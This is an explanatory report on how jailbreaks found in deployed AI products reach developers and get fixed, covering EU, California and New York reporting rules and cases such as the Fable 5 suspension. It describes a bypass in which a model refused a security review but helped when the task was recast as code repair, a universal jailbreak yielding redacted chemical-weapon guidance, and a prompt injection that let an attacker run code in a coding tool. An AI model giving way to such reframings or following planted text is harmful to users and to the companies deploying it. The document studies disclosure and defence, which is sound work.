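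Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses a finished AI system is a "deployer". A pharmacy that builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it under its own name is a "downstream provider".

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute requires developers of these models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

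The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that has led to none of these does not count, even if it could do so later. A breach of privacy may count even though no one is physically hurt, for example if the assistant shows one customer another's prescriptions.

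The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

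The same chapter commits developers to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and to give downstream companies, users and others a clear way to report them. The pharmacy can therefore report incidents, but the chapter does not require it to.

The pharmacy's choice matters because the developer has 15 days to report from when it learns that its model was involved. Suppose a customer takes a dangerous dose on the assistant's advice and spends a week in hospital. If the pharmacy tells the developer on day 2, the first report to the AI Office is due by day 17. If the pharmacy's lawyers take until day 20, the report is due by day 35. If the pharmacy says nothing, the developer may never have a deadline.

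The developer also needs the pharmacy's help to write the report. Under the code, the report must include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and a root cause analysis. The developer can look up the model's answers if it kept them, but only the pharmacy can find out what the customer did next. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants developers to document relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because such evidence is scattered and easily lost.

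Article 26 of the AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to tell the system's provider immediately about a serious incident, and then the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report it too. These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and a shop's chat assistant would probably not be high-risk anyway. The provider also may not have trained the model inside the system. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover model developers' separate duty under Article 55.

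The developer must also inform the pharmacy. Under Article 53 of the Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give downstream providers enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's transparency chapter commits signatories to keep that documentation up to date. A developer could reasonably list a known weakness among the model's limitations, but neither text expressly requires it to announce each new jailbreak.

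The Commission can now enforce these rules. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with an enormous amount of computing. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

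The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

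"Catastrophic" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An ordinary jailbreak therefore falls well outside the law, as does the case of the customer in hospital, though that case would count in the EU. Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm, and it covers a model deceiving its developer, not a user tricking a model.

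SB 53 does not require the pharmacy to report, but it does require the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. A deployer's employee who learned of a critical incident could therefore report it directly to the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to closely resemble California's law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, while California usually allows 15 days. The two laws define such incidents in much the same way, so New York will learn of disasters sooner, but developers still won't have to report most jailbreaks.

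| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Jailbreak without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Users of high-risk systems, to the provider and authorities; providers, to authorities | Users immediately; providers usually within 15 days; not yet in force | No |
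| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to New York | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |

None of these rules requires the pharmacy to report the forged-prescription jailbreak to the developer, or the developer to warn the bank and the tutoring service that rent the same model. Regulators could do little with thousands of reports of harmless jailbreaks, which is a reason to leave them out of mandatory reporting to governments. Companies in the same supply chain can often act on such reports the same day, so that reason doesn't apply to them.

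### Whether the US clearinghouse takes jailbreaks

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. Companies would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse must coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", find and confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

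The clearinghouse is mainly for flaws found with AI, rather than flaws in AI. The order never mentions jailbreaks. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and described its task as receiving and patching "cyber vulnerabilities". CISA's fact sheet of August 14, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting".

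If the pharmacy's assistant lets an attacker run code on the pharmacy's server, the faulty software could plausibly qualify under the order. A prompt that gets the model to explain forgery has no software patch and falls outside its wording. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting active incidents, such as an actual attack on the pharmacy, through the existing channels.

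The boundary is less firm in practice because Gold Eagle shares a system with CERT/CC, which handles some jailbreaks. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle screens submissions and removes duplicates, and that submissions meeting the rules for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the CERT/CC system that also receives FLARE-AI reports. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University expects the link with FLARE-AI to help CERT/CC alert companies that have built an affected model into their products. A deployer with a jailbreak to report should therefore try CERT/CC rather than Gold Eagle.

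It should also check where to send a report. CISA was due to launch a separate platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, anyone who wants CISA itself to act on a report must use the new platform after November 17, although people can still reach CERT/CC through the old one.

Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse and, separately, to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. Officials may therefore learn of serious jailbreaks in Claude directly from Anthropic, but its promise to report them doesn't cover other developers' models.

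The government could widen Gold Eagle to include jailbreaks, but the critics' doubts about its current work suggest it should wait. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a program of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the government would be more useful telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do. The pharmacy and the bank don't get that kind of notice about the models they rent.

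### Why a deployer might say nothing

With so few duties, whether a deployer reports a flaw depends mostly on what it stands to gain or lose. The conversation that reveals a flaw may contain a customer's prescriptions, so the pharmacy's privacy officer may prefer to share nothing outside the company. The pharmacy can largely avoid this problem by repeating the failure with an invented customer, but that takes staff time, and a bounty is unlikely to pay for it.

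Concerns about reputation and liability are harder to dismiss. If a forged prescription later harms somebody, a report could become evidence against the pharmacy, as it could against a developer. The developer also learns from the report that someone broke its usage policy through the pharmacy's account, so the pharmacy may fear a suspension. After the Fable 5 affair, a deployer might even worry that a report would lead to the model going offline, although that took government action and is unusual.

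Legal protection for sharing such information is uncertain. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, but a method of forging prescriptions may not count as a cyber threat. The law firm Wiley Rein warned that the act would expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a deployer's lawyers should check its status before relying on it. In the EU, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. The Commission's statement also covers reports to the authorities, not a pharmacy's email to its supplier.

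Many deployers have never considered the question. Piao and colleagues found that the companies whose disclosure policies don't mention AI are typically makers of generative AI applications. Their sample left out firms that only put a chatbot on their website, such as a pharmacy chain, and those firms are unlikely to be better prepared than the application makers.

The best reason for the pharmacy to report the flaw is that it can't repair the model itself. Its extra line of instructions may block the wording in the complaint but miss other wordings, or stop working when the developer releases a new version. A report gives the pharmacy a chance of a lasting fix. The written record can also help the pharmacy, because a company that reported a danger within two days is easier to defend than one that hid it.

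When the pharmacy reports a flaw, much of the benefit goes to the bank, the tutoring service and their customers, but the pharmacy does all the work and has all the legal worry. A deployer acting only in its own interest will therefore report too little. The developer is best placed to change this, because it gains from every report and writes the standard contract. It could promise not to suspend a deployer over a flaw reported in good faith, and could credit the deployer's next bill.

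### A checklist for the contract and the office

The pharmacy should settle the terms of reporting before it has anything to report. A large chain may be able to negotiate these terms with the developer, or with the host if it rents the model through one.

| Point | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Named contact | A person or monitored address for model flaws at each company, with a deputy |
| Response time | Acknowledgment within three business days, a first assessment within ten, and a faster route for danger to life |
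| Logs | Which conversations the pharmacy may share, with names removed, how long the developer keeps its own copies, and whether a host may pass them on |
| Model changes | Advance notice of new versions and retirements, and prompt notice of classifier changes that may affect the product |
| Known flaws | A general warning when a serious jailbreak affects the pharmacy's version, and another when the developer has fixed it |
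| Protection | No suspension or claim against the pharmacy merely because it reported a flaw |

The ten days are a suggestion, and a developer may need longer for a flaw that is hard to reproduce. Emergency classifier changes can't wait for a notice period, so the contract should require the developer to tell the pharmacy the same day.

A small deployer will probably have to accept the standard terms, but it can still set its own reporting procedure. Its support desk needs a category for dangerous or strange answers from the assistant, and one named employee should receive everything filed there. That employee records the time, model version and request ID, has someone run the comparison with the bare model, and decides within two business days whether to report the problem. If the bare model fails too, the employee should normally tell the developer, and anyone who decides otherwise should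 write down why. Reports of an injured customer or a leaked prescription should go to the lawyers the same day, because the time limits for other required reports, such as those under privacy law, may already have started.

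## Do flaws found outside reach the developer and get fixed?

A good reporting procedure at the pharmacy covers only the first steps in getting a flaw fixed. After someone finds a flaw, somebody must report it, the report must reach a team that can act on it, and that team must agree that the flaw is worth fixing. The fix must then work, and still work months later.

### What happens to 100 flaws

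A flaw can drop out at any of these stages. The rates in this table are invented, to show how the losses add up.

| Stage | Share that gets through (hypothetical) | Flaws left of 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 50% | 50 |
| Received by the right team | 60% | 30 |
| Accepted | 50% | 15 |
| Fixed | 70% | 10.5 |
| Still fixed on retest | 80% | 8.4 |

Each rate applies only to the flaws that got through the stage before, so the overall rate is the product 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.084. Only about 8 of the 100 flaws are permanently fixed, even though at least half get through each stage.

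The developer in this example could truthfully announce that it fixes 70% of the flaws it accepts. That figure excludes the 50 flaws that nobody reported and another 20 that are probably in support queues.

Improving every stage modestly can help more than perfecting one. If everyone who found a flaw reported it, about 17 flaws would stay fixed, and if every attempted fix succeeded, 12 would. Raising all five rates by ten percentage points would bring the number to 18.

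The calculation assumes one finder per flaw. If five people independently find the same jailbreak, and each has a 30% chance of getting a report to the right team, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Developers are therefore more likely to hear about jailbreaks that are easy to find than about obscure ones. The real difference is smaller, because a bad reporting form that stops one of the five will usually stop the others too.

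The count also gives every flaw equal weight. Eight lasting fixes out of 100 could be a decent result or a poor one, depending on whether they covered the most dangerous flaws or the ones easiest to fix.

### How Amazon's finding reached Anthropic

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented, though most of the documents come from people with a stake in it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal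 jailbreak.

Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the safeguards within days. Katie Moussouris, who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. The model refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

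Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". They place this before June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but they don't date the notice or name a source for it. Since the researchers were testing a model released on June 9, Anthropic could have had at most about two days' warning, far less than any customary embargo.

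The rest of the evidence is indirect. Anthropic wrote on the evening of June 12 that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the government's action, so it had the finding by then. Moussouris's account suggests that she received the paper before the government acted, which would mean Anthropic had it even earlier. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. That also implies that Anthropic knew about the finding, but the complaint may refer only to the talks on June 12.

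Accounts of other details conflict. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a blog post by thezvi that collects them, quotes a WIRED reporter's source as saying that Jassy first tried to phone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called Bessent when Amodei didn't answer. Even if that is true, the researchers could already have sent their paper. The *Financial Times*, quoted in the same post, reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models, not a problem specific to Anthropic.

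It is also unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative or at the White House's request (Fortune, 2026). A *Politico* source cited by Fortune said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, while WIRED's source said Amazon regularly tests models that run on its systems. If the government asked for the test, Amazon had an obvious reason to report the result to officials. But if the test was routine, going to the government within two days left almost no time for the normal disclosure process. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

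### From a disputed finding to a new classifier

The government moved much faster than a disclosure process would. At least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of June 11 or the next morning, according to Axios. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. The export control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

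The government and Anthropic mostly disagreed about whether the bypass was serious enough to require a fix or withdrawal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that gives access to a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It said that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

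Anthropic's later tests support its view of the demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those tests don't fully settle how dangerous the bypass was. The worry was that it might release abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had, and success on an easy problem that several models can solve doesn't show which of them could solve a hard one. thezvi proposes testing this on real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the code using Fable 5 and the bypass, and the result would be compared with attempts using the weaker models. He expects no difference, but the comparison would be better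 evidence than either side's assurances.

Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway. It trained a safety classifier and says that this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that whatever still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

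Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, because defenders need a model that repairs code and tests the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks in general and write that companies can usually fix one once they learn of it. The new classifier partly supports both views. It blocks the technique, but it also produces more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted.

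The classifier may have improved safety only slightly. When it blocks a request, the system sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterward gives its lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do. Anthropic might therefore never have built this classifier if the government had not intervened.

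The takedown also interrupted outside testing. As thezvi points out, controls on foreign nationals shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards and was well placed to check a fix.

In this case, the finding reached the developer in days and led to a fix within three weeks, but it got past the acceptance stage because of a government order. A finder without that kind of backing would have had to convince the developer that the flaw was severe or accept the developer's answer.

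### A more alarming report and an automatic reply

In October 2025, eight months before the Fable 5 affair, Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, using the mailbox its bounty program lists for model issues. His screenshots showed several extremely harmful answers, including redacted guidance on a chemical weapon. When he and Adam Gleave published their account in August 2026, he had still received only an automatic reply.

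He completed the first stage when he sent the report to the address the company specified. Nobody outside SpaceXAI knows whether it reached the right team. Perhaps nobody read the email, or someone read it and either rejected the report or fixed the jailbreak without telling him. He could run the same prompts again to see whether the jailbreak still worked, but if the model refused, he wouldn't know whether his report was the reason. A two-line reply from the company would have answered most of these questions.

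Going by the descriptions, the responses were out of proportion to the danger. A universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon drew no visible action, while a narrow one that found minor software bugs led to two models being taken offline worldwide. The comparison is rough, because the SpaceXAI jailbreak is known only from the finder's account and the two cases involve different companies and subjects. The US government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, which may have affected how officials treated the Amazon report.

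### Access and standing

Government testers have had better results than Barton-Cooper. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute look for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under voluntary arrangements, and OpenAI fixed some of the flaws they found within one business day. That is enough time to patch ordinary software or tighten a classifier setting, but hardly enough to retrain a large model, so these flaws probably had clear and limited fixes.

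The institutes have two advantages that are easy to confuse: access, which is what a tester can examine, and standing, which is the tester's ability to get an answer from the company.

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says both developers gave the institute in-depth access, including nonpublic tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how the safeguards fit together can see which one failed and write a report that the developer's engineers can use immediately. An outsider may need hundreds of attempts to learn the same thing, and may still report the failure without identifying its cause.

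A tester's standing with the developer matters more after the report is written. The government institutes already work with the developers' staff, so they don't depend on someone noticing an email. Developers also want the government's goodwill, which gives them a reason not to ignore the institutes.

| Finder | Access | Standing | Visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus, tested side by side | Anthropic's cloud host and major investor; its chief executive can reach the Treasury Secretary | New classifier, after a government order |
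| UK and US institutes | Nonpublic tools and safeguard details | Continuing work with the developers | OpenAI fixed some flaws within one business day |
| Barton-Cooper | Answers he could put in a screenshot | None evident at the company | Automatic reply |

A tester who has access to a model but no standing can write an excellent report that nobody reads. When a tester has standing but little access, everyone may take a warning seriously before anyone has checked it. The Fable 5 affair partly fits this second case, since senior officials acted on a technical paper within about a day and, by Anthropic's account, presented only verbal evidence.

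Even having both does not guarantee that a developer will accept a report. Developers listen to Gleave's organization, which tests models for them, but that only gets its reports to the right people.

An independent researcher can improve the evidence by running more trials, but usually has to get standing from someone else. A university, a journalist or a coordinator such as CERT/CC can provide some. The pharmacy has better logs than any outside researcher, but its business probably matters less to the developer than a large bank's would.

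### When the flaw appears in another company's product

The pharmacy's case has an extra step, because a customer who finds the jailbreak reports it to the pharmacy, which must recognize that the model may be at fault and pass the report on. Suppose deployers do this for one in five complaints. If customers report 50 of 100 flaws to deployers, only 10 reach the developer. At the other rates in the first table, the right team receives 6, accepts 3 and fixes about 2, and fewer than 2 of the fixes last.

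The remaining 40 complaints may look resolved, because many deployers will have applied a local fix and closed the case. Judging a case therefore requires knowing who received the report, who changed what, and whether the change protected other products on the same model.

| Case | Who received it | Who changed what | Other products on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Fable 5 finding | Anthropic and US officials | Anthropic added a safety classifier | Probably protected, since the classifier checks requests to Fable 5 |
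| Institutes' findings at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed some flaws | Protected if the fix was in the model or a shared safeguard |
| SpaceXAI jailbreak | The company's safety mailbox | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prompt injection in Cursor | Cursor | Cursor fixed its coding tool | Not protected by that fix |

The Cursor flaw that Piao and colleagues describe comes closest to the pharmacy's situation. Cursor is a coding tool that can use other companies' models, and the flaw let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The model probably contributed by following planted text, and the tool by letting the model's output run commands. Cursor could properly repair the tool, and doing so removed the worst consequence for its users. But a model that follows planted text in one coding tool may do so in another, whose maker would have to find the problem again.

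Amazon's researchers deliberately tested Fable 5 alongside two other models, and no customer complaint seems to have prompted the tests, so the Fable 5 bypass is not a clear example of a flaw that surfaced in a deployer's product.

A deployer's report can also fail because it arrives too late. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If the pharmacy's staff take six weeks to forward a request ID, the developer's copy of the conversation may be gone, leaving only the pharmacy's own log.

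A local filter and an upstream fix look the same on the pharmacy's website. Testing in three places usually separates them.

| Pharmacy's assistant | Bare model | Another product on the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | Complies | The pharmacy added a local filter |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The developer fixed the flaw for everyone |
| Refuses | Refuses | Complies | The other product uses an older version or a route without the classifier |
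| Complies | Refuses | Refuses | The pharmacy uses an older version, or its own instructions cause the failure |

The first row is the misleading case. A researcher, a journalist or the customer who complained would record the flaw as fixed if they revisited only the pharmacy's site.

### Testing again months later

A fixed flaw can return when the developer releases a new model, changes a classifier to reduce false alarms, or opens a new access route that bypasses the classifier. Suppose the forged-prescription jailbreak works 0 times in 100 just after the fix but 30 times in 100 on a new model nine months later. Customers are then exposed again, even though the developer closed the original case honestly.

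A useful retest covers the old model version as well as the current one, if the old one is still available. The old version's weights should not have changed, so if it used to comply and now refuses, the developer has probably changed something around the model, such as a classifier. If the old version still complies but the current one refuses, the developer may have fixed the flaw by retraining the new model, and deployers still using the old version remain at risk.

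As with the first test of a fix, the tester needs unseen wordings, and also enough attempts to support the conclusion. If a test produces no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Claiming that a safeguard blocks a technique more than 99% of the time therefore requires about 300 attempts without a failure.

FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak for a DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which shows why old jailbreaks are worth retesting. It doesn't show that a fix stopped working, because a jailbreak can be public without anyone having reported it to the developer or the developer having tried to fix it. A study of how long fixes last has to start with jailbreaks that have a known report date and a known fix, then retest all of them, including those whose finders have lost interest.

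Such a study needs the developers' cooperation or a coordinator's records. CERT/CC's note VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that affected most of the large developers, gives notification dates but no dates for the fixes, so a tester who reran those prompts today could not tell which fixes had lasted. Government institutes can do this more easily because they know what they reported and can ask the developer what it changed. CAISI's test of Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier is a retest of this kind, but it spanned only weeks.

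### How far to trust the published cases

These cases show that a fast repair and a long silence are both possible, but they can't show which is more common because of how each became public. The Fable 5 finding became public because a government took a popular model offline. Barton-Cooper wrote about SpaceXAI because he was dissatisfied and wanted a new reporting system. The institutes' findings became known because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to describe their work with them, and a company is more likely to disclose a one-day fix than a one-year delay.

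Confidential programs make this worse. A tester in OpenAI's biology bounty or Anthropic's weapons-related bounty can't freely tell the public that the company rejected a sound report or took months to act, while the company can announce a success whenever it likes. Many private reports may have led to good fixes that nobody announced, so the public record could understate successes as well as failures, but the developer has far more control over which cases become public.

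Even the detailed evidence on Fable 5 comes largely through Anthropic. The company measured the classifier's 99% success rate, ran the comparison with weaker models and relayed CAISI's opinion of the safeguards. Moussouris is an experienced judge of vulnerability reports, but Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and in June she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. The opposing claim, that the bypass threatened national security, rests on statements by officials and unnamed sources. The report, the takedown and the new classifier are well established, but the seriousness of the original flaw is much less certain.

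In the older case from Piao and colleagues, several providers of language systems largely failed to fix a shared weakness in how those systems handled text, in contrast to the quick repairs. The academics who found the weakness reported it to many companies and had little power over any of them, so their position was closer than Amazon's to that of a typical outside reporter.

### Figures that developers could publish

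Developers already have most of the data needed to replace the invented rates in the first table, and they could publish it without revealing any prompts.

| Figure | How to count it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Separately for researchers, deployers, hosts, users and governments, with duplicates marked | Whether flaws in customers' products reach the developer |
| Share accepted | By severity, with the reasons for rejection | Whether the rules or the quality of reports cause most rejections |
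| Time to fix | Share of accepted reports fixed within 7, 30 and 90 days | Whether serious cases wait |
| Retest results | Failure rate on unseen wordings, at the time of the fix and six months later | Whether fixes last |
| Added false alarms | Share of harmless test requests blocked before and after the fix | What the fix costs honest users |
| Deployers warned | Share of serious cases in which affected customers got a notice | Whether products on older versions had a chance to respond |

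The method of counting matters most for the time to fix. Suppose a developer accepts ten reports and fixes eight of them, after 1, 1, 3, 8, 20, 45, 60 and 90 days. The average is 28.5 days, which leaves out the two hardest cases because they are still open. If the developer fixes those after 200 and 300 days, the average rises to about 73 days, so fixing the remaining flaws makes its record look worse. The share of reports fixed within a set period avoids this problem. The developer fixed 5 of 10 within 30 days and 8 of 10 within 90, and later fixes don't change those figures.

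The share of reports accepted is the easiest figure for a developer to distort. A developer that excludes jailbreaks from its program can report a high acceptance rate for everything else, so it should count out-of-scope reports separately and say what happened to them. It could also raise its rate of lasting fixes by accepting only flaws that are easy to repair. An outside body would catch both distortions by sampling just a few dozen rejected reports a year.

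Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect that published figures of this kind could later support mandatory time limits for fixes. It would be better for regulators to see the figures before setting a limit, because otherwise the limit might be easy to meet for classifier changes and impossible for retraining.

The number of reports developers receive from deployers would be the most informative measure of what happens to jailbreaks found in downstream products. If a developer with 100,000 business customers received a dozen such reports in a year, most of the jailbreaks found would almost certainly be going unreported, and faster triage would do little to help. If it received thousands and accepted few, deployers could reasonably blame the developer.
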